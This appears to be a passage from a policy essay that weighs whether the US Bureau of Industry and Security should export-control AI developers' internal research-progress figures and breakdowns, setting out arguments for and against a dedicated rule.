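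BIS could instead cover only rates for particular research areas, which would exclude the company-wide headline figure. But the rule would depend on the loose reading of "necessary". A developer could also restate the table without rates, for example by telling a partner that reinforcement learning had produced most of the year's gains.

BIS could put the rule on firmer legal ground by covering only figures that identify a change to the training process and the improvement it produced. That would exclude the headline figure and most breakdowns but cover many method-level results. However, a rival can use the change itself, while the figure shows only that the change is worth using. The entry would therefore control training methods, and BIS could write it more simply as technology for the development of AI models above a threshold.

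BIS could write the 2020 software entry narrowly because a program has many features to list. A progress figure has little more than a value, a subject and a period. Any description detailed enough to make the figure useful for development soon becomes a description of the method.

### The case for a dedicated rule

A detailed progress figure can help a foreign laboratory as much as a large number of additional chips would. Suppose the laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and divides them equally among five research areas, only one of which is producing gains elsewhere. Only 20 of its experiments are useful. If it learns which area that is from an American breakdown of progress by area, it can run all 100 there without buying more chips. It makes little sense to let American companies tell rivals which experiments to skip when the United States restricts advanced chips partly to limit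 how many experiments those rivals can run.

Private figures can be valuable even when public estimates exist. Outsiders disagree about whether AI or a late start on reinforcement learning explains the acceleration in Anthropic's scores, and an internal breakdown could resolve the disagreement. The figures also lose value quickly, since a research area that was productive last year may be exhausted by next year, so a one-year control suits them well.

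A public rule would also be fairer than a series of letters like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Every developer could read and comment on the rule, and it would expire unless BIS extended it. The rule need not obstruct oversight, because BIS could exempt confidential reports to allied parliaments and safety institutes. Under the 2012 rule, BIS can add licence exceptions for a particular temporary item if the Defense and State Departments agree.

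### The case against

Controls work poorly on information that people can restate in a few words. Someone can rephrase "twice as fast" as "what took a year now takes six months", or show it in a graph without numbers. Outsiders can infer much the same thing from release dates and public scores. If a company stops publishing a figure, this may also suggest that something has changed. Once someone lawfully publishes the figure, it is no longer secret anywhere.

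Foreign researchers could make and share their own estimates from public data, which would ordinarily be outside the EAR. An American company might then need a licence to confirm privately an estimate that a group in London had already posted. ECRA describes this kind of unilateral control as generally less effective.

The rule would mainly burden American laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers and would need licences before showing most of them internal dashboards. BIS could exempt permanent staff, as it did for model weights, but visiting researchers and outside evaluators would still face delays. Companies would also have a legal reason to measure less, or to put less in writing, while regulators and the public are trying to find out how fast AI research is moving.

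The case for control is persuasive for method-level results and some detailed breakdowns. BIS could protect most of their valuable content with an entry for unpublished training methods and the experimental results that disclose those methods. Adding general rates of progress to that entry would cover many more documents but keep little more useful information from rivals.
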